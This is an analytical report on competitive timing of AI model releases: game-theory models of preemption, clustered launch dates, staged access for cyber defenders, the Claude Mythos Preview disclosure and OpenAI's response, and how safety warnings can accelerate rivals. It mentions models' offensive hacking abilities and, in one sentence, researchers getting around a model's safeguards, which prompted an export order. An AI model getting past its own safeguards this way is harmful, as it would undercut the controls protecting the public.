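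A firm's beliefs about its rival matter more if a shared launch is worth 80, perhaps because two launches at once attract extra customers, and waiting adds 30. A firm that expects its rival to launch now gets 80 by launching and 70 by waiting. A firm that expects its rival to wait gets 100 by launching and 110 by waiting. Each firm does what it expects the other to do, so a rumour that one will launch could lead both to launch.

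Real firms can choose any date, and each would like to launch a day before the other. The first launch therefore gets earlier, and the product poorer, until going first is worth no more than going second. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of being beaten equalises two firms' profits in this way. They also found that both firms can wait until a late date if going first gains them little.

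### How early, and with how many firms

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this reasoning to AI. Qi assumes that a model's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then slowly, and that better models do less harm. In the main numerical example, the first firm to launch takes 70% of the market. A firm with no competitor would launch at time 2.40, when its model has reached 91% of the highest possible quality. The best launch time for society is 2.64. With two firms, the first launch comes at 0.38, when the model has reached only 32% of the highest possible quality.

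The assumption that more development makes a model safer is reasonable for faults such as made-up answers, but less so for dangerous skills. A longer-trained model may be better at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit.

Qi also predicts that rivals will launch at the same moment, but the numbers in the example do not support this. A firm whose rival launches at 0.38 earns 0.15 by launching alongside it and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so one early launch and one late launch would fit the model better. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, found that two firms never move together in their model, though three or more can. If being second is much better than being third, firms race for second place and the second launch comes early. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to launch even earlier, and if being alone for a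 while pays little extra, the first two launches happen together. Firms in this model learn nothing from each other's moves, so a cluster of launches need not mean that one company's news prompted the others.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of extra competitors. Qi finds that each one brings the first launch forward. With the same numbers, Qi's formula gives a date of about 0.17 for three firms, because the two followers share the remaining 30% of the market. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, studied a market where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. They found that competitors beyond the second did not bring the first entry forward. The results probably differ because of what followers earn, which Qi assumes rather than estimates from AI companies' sales.

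### Launching too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that competition can also make firms wait too long. It considers two firms, each with a model that may be unsafe, that can launch in the first of two periods or hold back. A firm that launches early finds out whether its model is safe and can withdraw it if not. A firm that holds back runs internal tests, which may miss problems, and watches what happens to its rival. The first firm to launch a safe model keeps more than half of the market.

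Suppose each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a safe launch earns 1, an accident costs 1, and internal tests would catch every problem. An early launch loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55) and reveals nothing the tests would miss, so the firms would do best if both waited. But if the first mover keeps 80% of the market instead of half, it gains 0.30 by going first whenever both models turn out to be safe.

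If the two models' risks are unrelated, both are safe about 20% of the time, and going first gains 0.06 on average, less than the expected loss of 0.10. If the models are always either both safe or both unsafe, the gain rises to 0.135 and both firms launch early. Similar technology therefore makes a rush more likely. Even with unrelated risks, a firm that expects its rival to launch will launch too, because the two would split the market and the expected loss, and its 0.05 share of the loss is less than the 0.06 gain. Choi and colleagues call this motive fear of missing out.

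The opposite problem appears when tests are weaker and the danger is greater. Suppose two firms have near-identical models with a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 70% of problems, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. A firm that launches alone earns 0.04 on average, while its rival waits, launches only if nothing goes wrong, and earns 0.16. If neither launches early, each earns about 0.05. So neither goes first, although together they would earn 0.20 if one did and only 0.09 if neither did.

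This is too much waiting for the firms. But Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would greatly harm other people, society does best when no firm launches early, unless the later period matters much more than the first. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model before it does further damage, but a firm cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

A rival's silence can also delay a launch. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2021) models two players who compete to be first to invest in a project that may be worthless. Each may privately discover a fault and drop out, so a player whose rival has not moved cannot tell whether the rival is still waiting or has given up.

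For example, suppose a project has a 50% chance of being sound, and that if it is unsound, each player has a 50% chance of having found a fault by now. A player that has found no fault would put the chance that the project is sound at 67%. If it also knew that its rival had found none, it would put the chance at 80%. A player that needs 75% confidence would therefore invest now if test results were public and wait if they were private. By the same logic, requiring AI companies to publish bad safety results could lead them to launch sooner. This concern is greatest when the winner takes everything. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that openness is more likely to be the better policy when the second mover also earns a good return, as runners-up in AI often do.

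### The record of close launches

AI companies have often launched within a day or two of each other.

| Date | Launches | Time apart |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; OpenAI's video model Sora | Same day |
| 13–14 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o; new Gemini models at Google's annual conference | One day |
| 23–24 July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1; Mistral's Large 2 | One day |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1; Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | Same day |
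| 17–18 November 2025 | xAI's Grok 4.1; Google's Gemini 3 Pro | One day |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | Minutes |
| 1–3 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Two days |
| 22 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | About 90 minutes |
| 7 October 2026 | OpenAI's Intelligent UI for GPT-6; Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | Same day |

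The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both presented their 5 February models as going beyond coding. On 22 September both emphasised lower prices. Lü Qian (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices and launch new models on the same day*, reported that OpenAI launched first that day. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, described OpenAI as responding to Anthropic, while Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, said that the two launched within hours of each other. Reporters can present one same-day launch as a response to the other even when they disagree about which came first.

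#### More than chance?

A list of close launches cannot show that companies time them deliberately, because it leaves out launches that had no others close to them. Qi treats November 2025 as a striking confirmation of clustering, saying that four leading models launched "within six days". By the paper's dates, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 launched a week apart, and GPT-5.1 began to appear on 12 November, five days before Grok. Qi does not test whether such a cluster is unusual.

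OpenAI and Anthropic shared three launch dates in 2026, and the likelihood of this happening by chance can be roughly estimated. If each had launched something on 12 working days chosen at random from the roughly 230 between January and early December, the chance of three or more shared dates would be about 2%, which would make the overlap look deliberate. With 20 launches each, the chance would be about 25%. If both companies also avoided Mondays and Fridays, those 20 launches each would give a chance of more than half, and all three shared dates did fall between Tuesday and Thursday.

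How likely the launches were to coincide by chance therefore depends on how many launches one counts. The shared date in October involved a small model and a new interface, so a fair count must include every launch of that size, which favours the higher figures. The five companies that compete most directly form ten pairs, and each pair adds chances for a coincidence. The launches minutes apart on 5 February are harder to attribute to chance, though less so if both companies usually publish at the same time of day.

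Launches can also cluster because companies face the same pressures. Lü attributes the September price cuts partly to cheaper Chinese models, which had been taking customers from both American companies. Holidays and conferences also affect timing. Google had published the date of its May 2024 conference well in advance, so OpenAI could have chosen to launch the day before to take some of the attention.

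#### Research or only attention

Moving an announcement by a day cannot change research that took months. A company that responds to a rival within 90 minutes must already have had a tested model, a price list and benchmark scores ready, though it could still have changed the price that morning or cut short a final check. A same-day launch is therefore better evidence of a finished model held in reserve than of faster work.

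Companies' responses to a rival's launch are better evidence of faster work. In December 2025, after Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on major benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI and moved resources from other planned products to speed up its response, according to Qi. The launch changed what people worked on, though OpenAI might have cut other projects anyway.

### Three dates that rivals confuse

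A capability has at least three dates: when the developer first has it, when the developer announces it, and when outsiders can use it. Rivals usually see only the last two, even though the first shows who is ahead.

The September 2026 launches show how far apart these dates can be. On 1 September, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, Altman said that OpenAI had finished training Astra some time earlier and had slowed later models where necessary to leave time for safety work. Yicai's *Anthropic releases a new model, and OpenAI says its own will put safety first* (2026) reported that Astra would arrive soon, but that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI published the full announcement on 3 September. A rival that dated OpenAI's progress from that announcement would have placed it too late, and one that tested only the public version would have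 missed the most advanced cyber features.

A company can also reveal a model before releasing it. OpenAI revealed a model through its Navier–Stokes proof three days after the model found the proof, and long before anyone outside the company could use the model. Announcing early gets a company attention, and perhaps keeps customers from signing with a competitor, but it also gives rivals more time to respond before the company earns anything from sales.

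A developer can also release a model in stages. Qi describes a rollout that moves from a research paper to limited access and then general release. The developer learns how risky the model is during the early stages, while few people can be harmed. In Qi's model, a stronger first-mover advantage shortens the limited stage, because the developer loses more customers with each week of restricted access.

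### A head start for defenders

The most detailed model of who should get access first concerns software security. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that gives a new AI model to defenders at once and to attackers after a delay it chooses. The two sides then race to attack or repair the same software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users still have to install. Attackers can also study a shipped repair to work out the flaw it fixes.

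To estimate how fast each step goes, the researchers had five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, judge benchmark evidence. The average times below follow from the copies' estimates for a single flaw. The older model is Claude Opus 4.6, and the newer one is Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who has the newer model | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders ship a repair |
|---|---|---|
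| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving everyone the newer model speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it helps attackers more because they have fewer steps. Withholding it from everyone also leaves attackers ahead. Defenders finish first only if they have the newer model and attackers do not.

In the full model, with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. With one flaw, the best head start was about 12 weeks. Some head start was the lab's best choice in 80–95% of simulations that varied the estimated speeds. That finding is more reliable than the exact number of weeks, which depends on an assumed cost of delay that could not be estimated from public data. Anthropic's Project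 Glasswing was a staged release of this kind, giving selected partners early access to Mythos Preview.

The model has only one lab. With several, a competitor might release a similar AI system in week six, which would give attackers the capability anyway, and the first lab would have lost sales without gaining anything. Labs that expect this have less reason to offer defenders a long head start, as in the hypothetical case where each firm launches now because the other might. A shared schedule would solve the problem only if each lab trusted the others to keep to it.

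### Government access before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. News of a submission would be valuable to a rival, because it would mean that a launch was probably less than a month away.

Rivals would also learn less from a release date about who is ahead. Suppose two labs launch equally good models on the same day, but one gave officials 30 days of access and the other gave none. The first lab had its model at least 30 days before launch, yet the two labs appear level to rivals. If every lab gave exactly 30 days of access, rivals could subtract that period from each release date. If the period can be anything up to 30 days, they can do this only when labs publish the date access began.

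Early access need not delay a launch, since officials can examine the model while the lab finishes its own tests. Where it does cause a delay, firms have an incentive to opt out. In the invented case, each firm gets 80 if both wait the month, but a firm that skips the wait gets 100. It would comply only if the penalty for skipping exceeded 20, perhaps through lost government contracts. Foreign developers may face no such penalty. A lab that complies would also find it harder to respond overnight to a rival's launch, unless it kept an already examined model in reserve.

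Qi argues that if developers had to freeze their models during a compulsory waiting period, they would finish earlier to make up for the delay and so launch worse models. The paper's equations do not support this, because the delay reduces the rewards for going first and for going second in the same proportion. Firms would still finish at 0.38 and would launch models of the same quality, but later. A freeze could do harm in other ways, for example by stopping a developer from fixing a fault that officials had found.

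Thirty days is also short compared with the head starts in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Software companies take about 63 days on average to get a flaw repaired, according to the industry data that Landolt and colleagues used. Officials who found a flaw on the first day of access could warn the software company, but many of its customers would still be running the old version when the model came out.

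## Safety warnings that also advertise progress: Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that publicly warns defenders about what its new model can do also informs its competitors. Anthropic issued such a warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within a month OpenAI had a model that was nearly as good at breaking into computers.

### The announcement

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.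 The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Programmers had already repaired these three, so Anthropic could describe them safely. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the details in April. A rival that doubted the announcement could therefore expect to check much of it later.

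Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

The announcement also included benchmark scores, so rivals did not have to infer the model's strength from the flaws it had found. Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

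### Acceleration or coincidence

Ding reports that Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory on 21 April. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, 16 days after Anthropic had estimated that its rivals were at least six months behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had succeeded. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

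Five successes can't be split more evenly than three to two, so the simulation gave no real evidence that Anthropic's model was better. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack. Anthropic may have kept a lead, but a much smaller one than it had described.

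On 7 May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that the model was roughly on par with Mythos, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* presented it as a competitor. But OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company mainly trained the model to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 would write an attack on a known flaw only for approved defenders, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run the attack against a live target.

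The order of events makes OpenAI look as if it was chasing Anthropic. Most of the work was under way before the announcement, though.

| OpenAI's step | Date | Timing relative to the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber begins | 5 February | Two months before |
| Pretraining of GPT-5.5 ends | By late March | Before |
| Trusted Access expands | 14 April | One week after |
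| GPT-5.5 comes out | 23 April | 16 days after |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview begins | 7 May | One month after |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) introduced the programme that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions. It accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman called the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "high" level of cyber risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore publicly warned about one of its own models two months before Anthropic did.

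In late March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* covered a memo in which Altman told staff that a strong model would be ready in "a few weeks". OpenAI had finished pretraining, the long first stage of training, on the model, codenamed Spud, and was closing its video app Sora partly to free computing power for it. Early on 7 April, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that everything at OpenAI depended on Spud. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) later confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5.

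GPT-5.5's cyber skills were therefore mostly not a response to the announcement. Its release date fits the timetable Altman had already given his staff, so the announcement could have moved it by a week or two at most. OpenAI may have heard about Mythos before 7 April, because Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks and one of them, Microsoft, is a major investor in OpenAI. But a few weeks is too short to plan and pretrain a new model.

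The two expansions of Trusted Access are the most likely reactions to Anthropic. They gave more defenders access to existing models, which does not count as acceleration by Ding's standard. Ding also concludes that public records are not enough to determine whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

A shared trend explains the close timing better. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model six months ahead of its rival can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, and a model 18 months ahead can complete tasks 14 times as long. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. When two companies make the same unexpected jump within weeks of each other, they have probably been using similar methods and amounts of computing power.

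OpenAI also learned less from the announcement than outsiders did, because it could compare the published scores with those of Spud, its own unreleased model. Anthropic could not make that comparison. Its estimate of a six-to-18-month head start served its interests by making restricted access look more worthwhile, but a company that cannot see its rivals' unreleased models could also make that mistake in good faith.

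### How a truthful warning can spur a rival

Ding's model shows when safety warnings would speed up rivals, but the Mythos case does not show that they do. The warnings in the model include no benchmark scores, while Anthropic's announcement did.

In the model's numerical example, a lab's evaluation of one of its projects has a 20% chance of producing verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The project has a 70% chance of being advanced if there is such evidence and a 10% chance if there is none. Only the lab knows how advanced its project is. If it has evidence, it can publish a warning or keep quiet.

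The lab's return from a warning is its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents plus any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Preparing the warning lowers the lab's payoff by between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. If the warning makes the rival accelerate, an advanced lab loses 3 and a less advanced lab loses 1, because the advanced lab has a more valuable lead to protect.

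The rival sees only whether there was a warning. Accelerating lowers its payoff by 3, and by another 3 if the danger is confirmed, because an accident would harm the rival too. Catching up raises its payoff by 10, but only if the lab is advanced. After a warning, the rival gains by accelerating if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the lab is advanced. Before any news it puts that chance at 22%, so it keeps to its planned pace.

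#### Why advanced labs stay silent more often

Suppose the return from a warning is 4. If the rival never reacted, every lab with evidence would publish a warning whenever its costs were below 4. Advanced labs would then publish 70% of the warnings, so the rival would do better to accelerate.

If the rival always reacted, an advanced lab would publish only when its costs were below 1, and a less advanced lab only when its costs were below 3. Advanced labs would then send only about 44% of the warnings, so the rival would do better not to accelerate.

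The equilibrium is in between. The rival accelerates after 60.6% of warnings. Advanced labs publish 18.2% of the dangers they find, and the others publish 28.3%, so 60% of warnings come from advanced labs. At that share, the rival does equally well whether it accelerates or not. It always believes the danger is real, but it knows that advanced labs, which have the most to hide, publish less often, so it puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 60% instead of 70%.

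A lab with evidence and costs of 3 would publish its evidence if it were less advanced, but withhold the same evidence if it were advanced.

#### Why larger rewards bring more acceleration

A government that wanted more warnings might pay labs to publish them. More labs would then do so, with a proportionally greater increase among advanced labs. The rival's estimate would rise above 60%, so the rival would start to accelerate after every warning. That would lead some advanced labs to stop publishing. The process would settle only when the estimate returned to 60%, with more warnings than before and the rival accelerating after a larger share of them.

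| Return from a warning | 0.75 | 2.475 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that publish a danger they find | 3.4% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Other labs that publish a danger they find | 5.3% | 17.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Rival's estimate that the sender is advanced | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60.9% |
| Warnings that trigger acceleration | 11.4% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

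The estimate starts to rise only once the return passes 6.6, by which point the rival already accelerates after every warning. Each warning causes more acceleration at a return of 4 or 6 than at 2, but an official who checked that published warnings were true, and that their senders were no more advanced than before, would find nothing wrong.

In the example, a warning lets defenders cut the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, while acceleration adds 4. With a return of 4, the average warning cuts the risk by about 0.58 percentage points (3 − 0.606 × 4). Only 4.2% of all projects produce a warning, so overall risk falls by 0.024 percentage points. With a return of 7, each warning adds 1 percentage point of risk and 7.7% of projects produce one, so overall risk rises by 0.077 percentage points. Both changes are small next to the starting risk of 3.6%, but the important result is that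 a larger return turns the warnings from a net benefit into a net harm.

In the example, a lab gains 0.75 from the lower accident risk alone. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no outside reward. The lab pays for the warning and suffers if the rival speeds up, so it publishes only if the safety benefit is larger than the extra danger. Outside rewards remove this guarantee. Altman's remark, if right, would matter here because a lab that publishes partly for the marketing might do so even when the warning makes an accident more likely.

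When the return is 1 or less, all labs might stay silent because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof that the sender is ahead. Ding argues that this belief is unreasonable, since less advanced labs have more to gain from breaking the silence.

#### The confidential channel

Labs can also tell defenders about a danger without telling rivals. In Ding's example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it cuts accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and brings the lab a return of 3.75 instead of 4.

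An advanced lab then gives up only 0.25 by choosing the confidential report. Since acceleration lowers its payoff by 3, the lab will warn publicly only if the chance of acceleration is no more than 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%. If the chance were any higher, all the advanced labs would report confidentially, public warnings would come only from less advanced labs, and the rival would stop reacting to them. The share of public warnings that trigger acceleration therefore falls from 60.6% to 8.3%. About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel, and both kinds of lab report more dangers than before. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

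If publication were compulsory, advanced labs could no longer withhold warnings. The rival would know that 70% of warnings came from advanced labs and would accelerate after every one. With the same numbers, accident risk would rise by 0.2 points. A law that made labs report confidentially to defenders would instead cut the risk by 0.4 points if nothing leaked.

Leaks are a serious problem for this advice. Anthropic used a confidential channel for several weeks before its public announcement, but its partners included Google, which builds competing models. Several of the organisations best able to repair the world's software are racing to build AI. Keeping a secret among more than 50 organisations would also be hard, and a leak would reveal the progress without giving the developer a say in how it was explained.

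#### What the model leaves out

Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate how real companies behave. The model has one rival, which reacts once. Real rivals differ in how much it would cost them to speed up. Ding finds that when these costs differ, a larger reward does raise rivals' estimate of the sender's progress, but by less than if they did not react.

More important for the Mythos case, the rival in the model has no private information about its own progress, whereas OpenAI had Spud. The model also leaves out attackers who learn from a warning what AI can now do, and governments that might seize on the warning. It assumes the rival can still catch up.

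### Warnings that look like manipulation

In Ding's analysis, a rival always believes that the danger is real. Altman's remark raises the possibility that a rival might not believe the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies this possibility. The two labs in its model decide whether to share their evidence and whether to start a costly safety project.

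Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and would join a safety project if it thought the chance were above 50%. An honest competitor would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. A warning from that competitor would raise the lab's estimate to 79%, and the lab would join. But if the lab thinks half of its competitors would issue a warning whatever they found, the same warning would raise its estimate only to about 43%, and it would not join.

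The ICML model therefore implies that a lab harms its own cause by selecting the most alarming evidence, because its competitor will expect this and discount whatever it receives. A warning is most credible when the competitor is nearly able to verify the evidence on its own.

Even good evidence of danger may not lead the labs to act, because each fears losing its place in the race if it starts the safety project. Both therefore wait for a higher level of risk than they should before acting, so a warning that ought to convince them does not. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the term for systems that stay as they are until something pushes them unusually hard.

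Together, the two models imply a dilemma for the sender. The competitor most able to verify a warning has nearly the same capability, and so also has the best chance of catching up. In April that competitor was OpenAI, which could judge the danger better than almost anyone outside Anthropic because it was about to release a model with similar skills. A lab far behind would be less of a competitive threat, but it would have to take the warning on trust.

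*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how a "warning shot", meaning a real but limited disaster that nobody can dispute, affects a winner-takes-all race to AGI. The disaster makes the competitors think AI is more dangerous, but they are still under pressure to get there first, and in some cases the race speeds up. In this model, the disaster helps only if it leads governments to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for damage.

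### Reactions in China

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but Chinese analysts followed the announcement closely. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that few analysts doubted Anthropic's claims about the model. The analysts disagreed about why the company had restricted access.

A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision, arguing that people would prepare for the threat only if it was disclosed, and that releasing the model could cause a catastrophe. GeekPark's sister publication Founder Park joked that Anthropic had found a new source of income in "collecting protection money". It also argued that if American companies stopped selling their best models to the public, labs that were behind could no longer train on the models' answers or find out how the models solved problems.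 Another commentator, Cyber Zen Heart, noted that participants would eventually pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. The commentator thought the safety concern was genuine but also saw the restriction as a statement about pricing power.

China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm, expected the programme to leave China further behind in cyber defence and more exposed to attacks. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws, but no Chinese company could use the model to find and repair those flaws.

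This is partly exaggerated, because anyone, including a Chinese hospital, can install a fix to open-source software once it is public, although attackers can study the fix too. The analysts had a stronger case about software that Chinese companies write themselves, which Anthropic's partners had no reason to check.

The announcement does not seem to have discouraged Chinese labs. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tang clearly thought Chinese labs could catch up, but Z.ai competes for investors, so his public promise is weak evidence of how close they were. It is also no evidence that Z.ai changed its plans because of Mythos.

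The episode may have changed how openly China will reveal such a model. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced systems. Four ChinaTalk writers then gave estimates from 10% to 45% for the chance that the Chinese government would keep a Mythos-level model to itself. If it did, American labs would have to judge Chinese progress from rumours, and they could easily overestimate it.

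### The export-control order

In early June Anthropic released two newer models. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and kept the more capable Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. On 12 June, a US Commerce Department order barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

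According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order came after an American company complained that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The department cited its power to control technologies essential to national security, and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Mayer Brown calls the move unprecedented because the department had long advised that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

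Anthropic thought the government had made a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had seen the method find only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that applying this standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 was back online the next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's customers had been without it for almost three weeks.

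The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so it was not a direct response to the April announcement. But Mayer Brown thought that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, and Anthropic had published much of that information itself. Companies that fear such orders have a reason besides competition to keep dangerous findings quiet.

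### A danger, a product or a national asset

Anthropic's April announcement described Mythos Preview in all three ways. It warned that if such capabilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, listed the prices participants would pay, and argued that the United States and its allies needed "a decisive lead in AI technology". On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presented the model as a cloud service that would help security teams work faster.

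In Ding's example, how a lab describes its model can change whether a rival speeds up. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab is advanced, so catching up is worth an average of 5 to it. If the lab presents its model as a product and the rival has no reason to expect danger, accelerating costs 3 and is worthwhile. If the lab proves that the model is dangerous, accelerating costs 6 and the rival keeps to its plans. A lab that has to reveal its progress anyway may therefore benefit from disclosing the danger too. It needs to prove the danger, because a rival that dismisses the warning as marketing will react as it would to a product launch.

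When a company describes a model as a national asset, foreign competitors infer that the company means to keep them behind. The IDC analysts read the programme this way. The same description gives the company's own government a reason to decide who may use the model. According to Axios, the Wall Street Journal reported in late April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Around the same time, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state governments and foreign allies sign up for its own programme.

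The two models had similar cyber skills, so if officials were responding only to capability, they should have treated the companies more alike. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 mainly as a product, and its president, Greg Brockman, had called it "a big step towards more agentic and intuitive computing".

There are other possible explanations besides the descriptions. OpenAI had put stricter safeguards on its public model and had been vetting defenders since February, while Anthropic had no comparable system for screening large numbers of users. Anthropic had also been in a public dispute with the Pentagon before it announced Mythos. The June order concerned models newer than GPT-5.5 and a specific report about their safeguards.

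By the end of June, the difference in treatment had narrowed. On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department partly relaxed its order against Anthropic, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models to a small group of trusted partners first.

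## Reveals meant to slow a race

Anthropic's warning in April revealed its progress to rivals as a side effect. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately published details of their progress, hoping to help the leading labs slow down together.

A lab that wants its rivals to slow down has to show them how far along it is, because a weak lab might call for a slowdown in order to catch up. It also has to give them evidence that it is holding back too, and that they would find out quickly if it cheated. A powerful demonstration shows only the lab's strength, and it may make rivals hurry.

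### Promising not to use an advantage

In Fearon's model, leaders try to convince an opponent that they will fight. Patell and Guest asked the opposite question of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI gave it the means. They call this strategy restraint, though it doesn't require the United States to slow its research. Its main purpose is to stop a frightened rival from attacking first, but Patell and Guest note that the same fear could push a rival into reckless AI development to keep up.

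Tying hands works less well for promises of restraint than for threats. In Fearon's account, a leader who makes a public threat loses support at home by backing down. For a promise of restraint to work the same way, voters would have to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do this, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a country that had lost its independence might not get the chance. A fine that looks enormous today might also look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

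For a promise to hold, an aggressive government must lose more than it gains by breaking it, even after AI has changed the balance of power. Patell and Guest call the alternative a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten others' survival. A company could do something similar by selling most of its computing power to customers on long contracts, so that it could not quickly move the chips back to research.

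How much a leader has to prove depends on what its rival already fears. Suppose a rival would take drastic action if it saw more than a 30% chance that the United States would use AI to crush it. It sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country that much power, a 60% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that it would then use the power. The product is 15%, which is below the rival's threshold, so it needs no reassurance.

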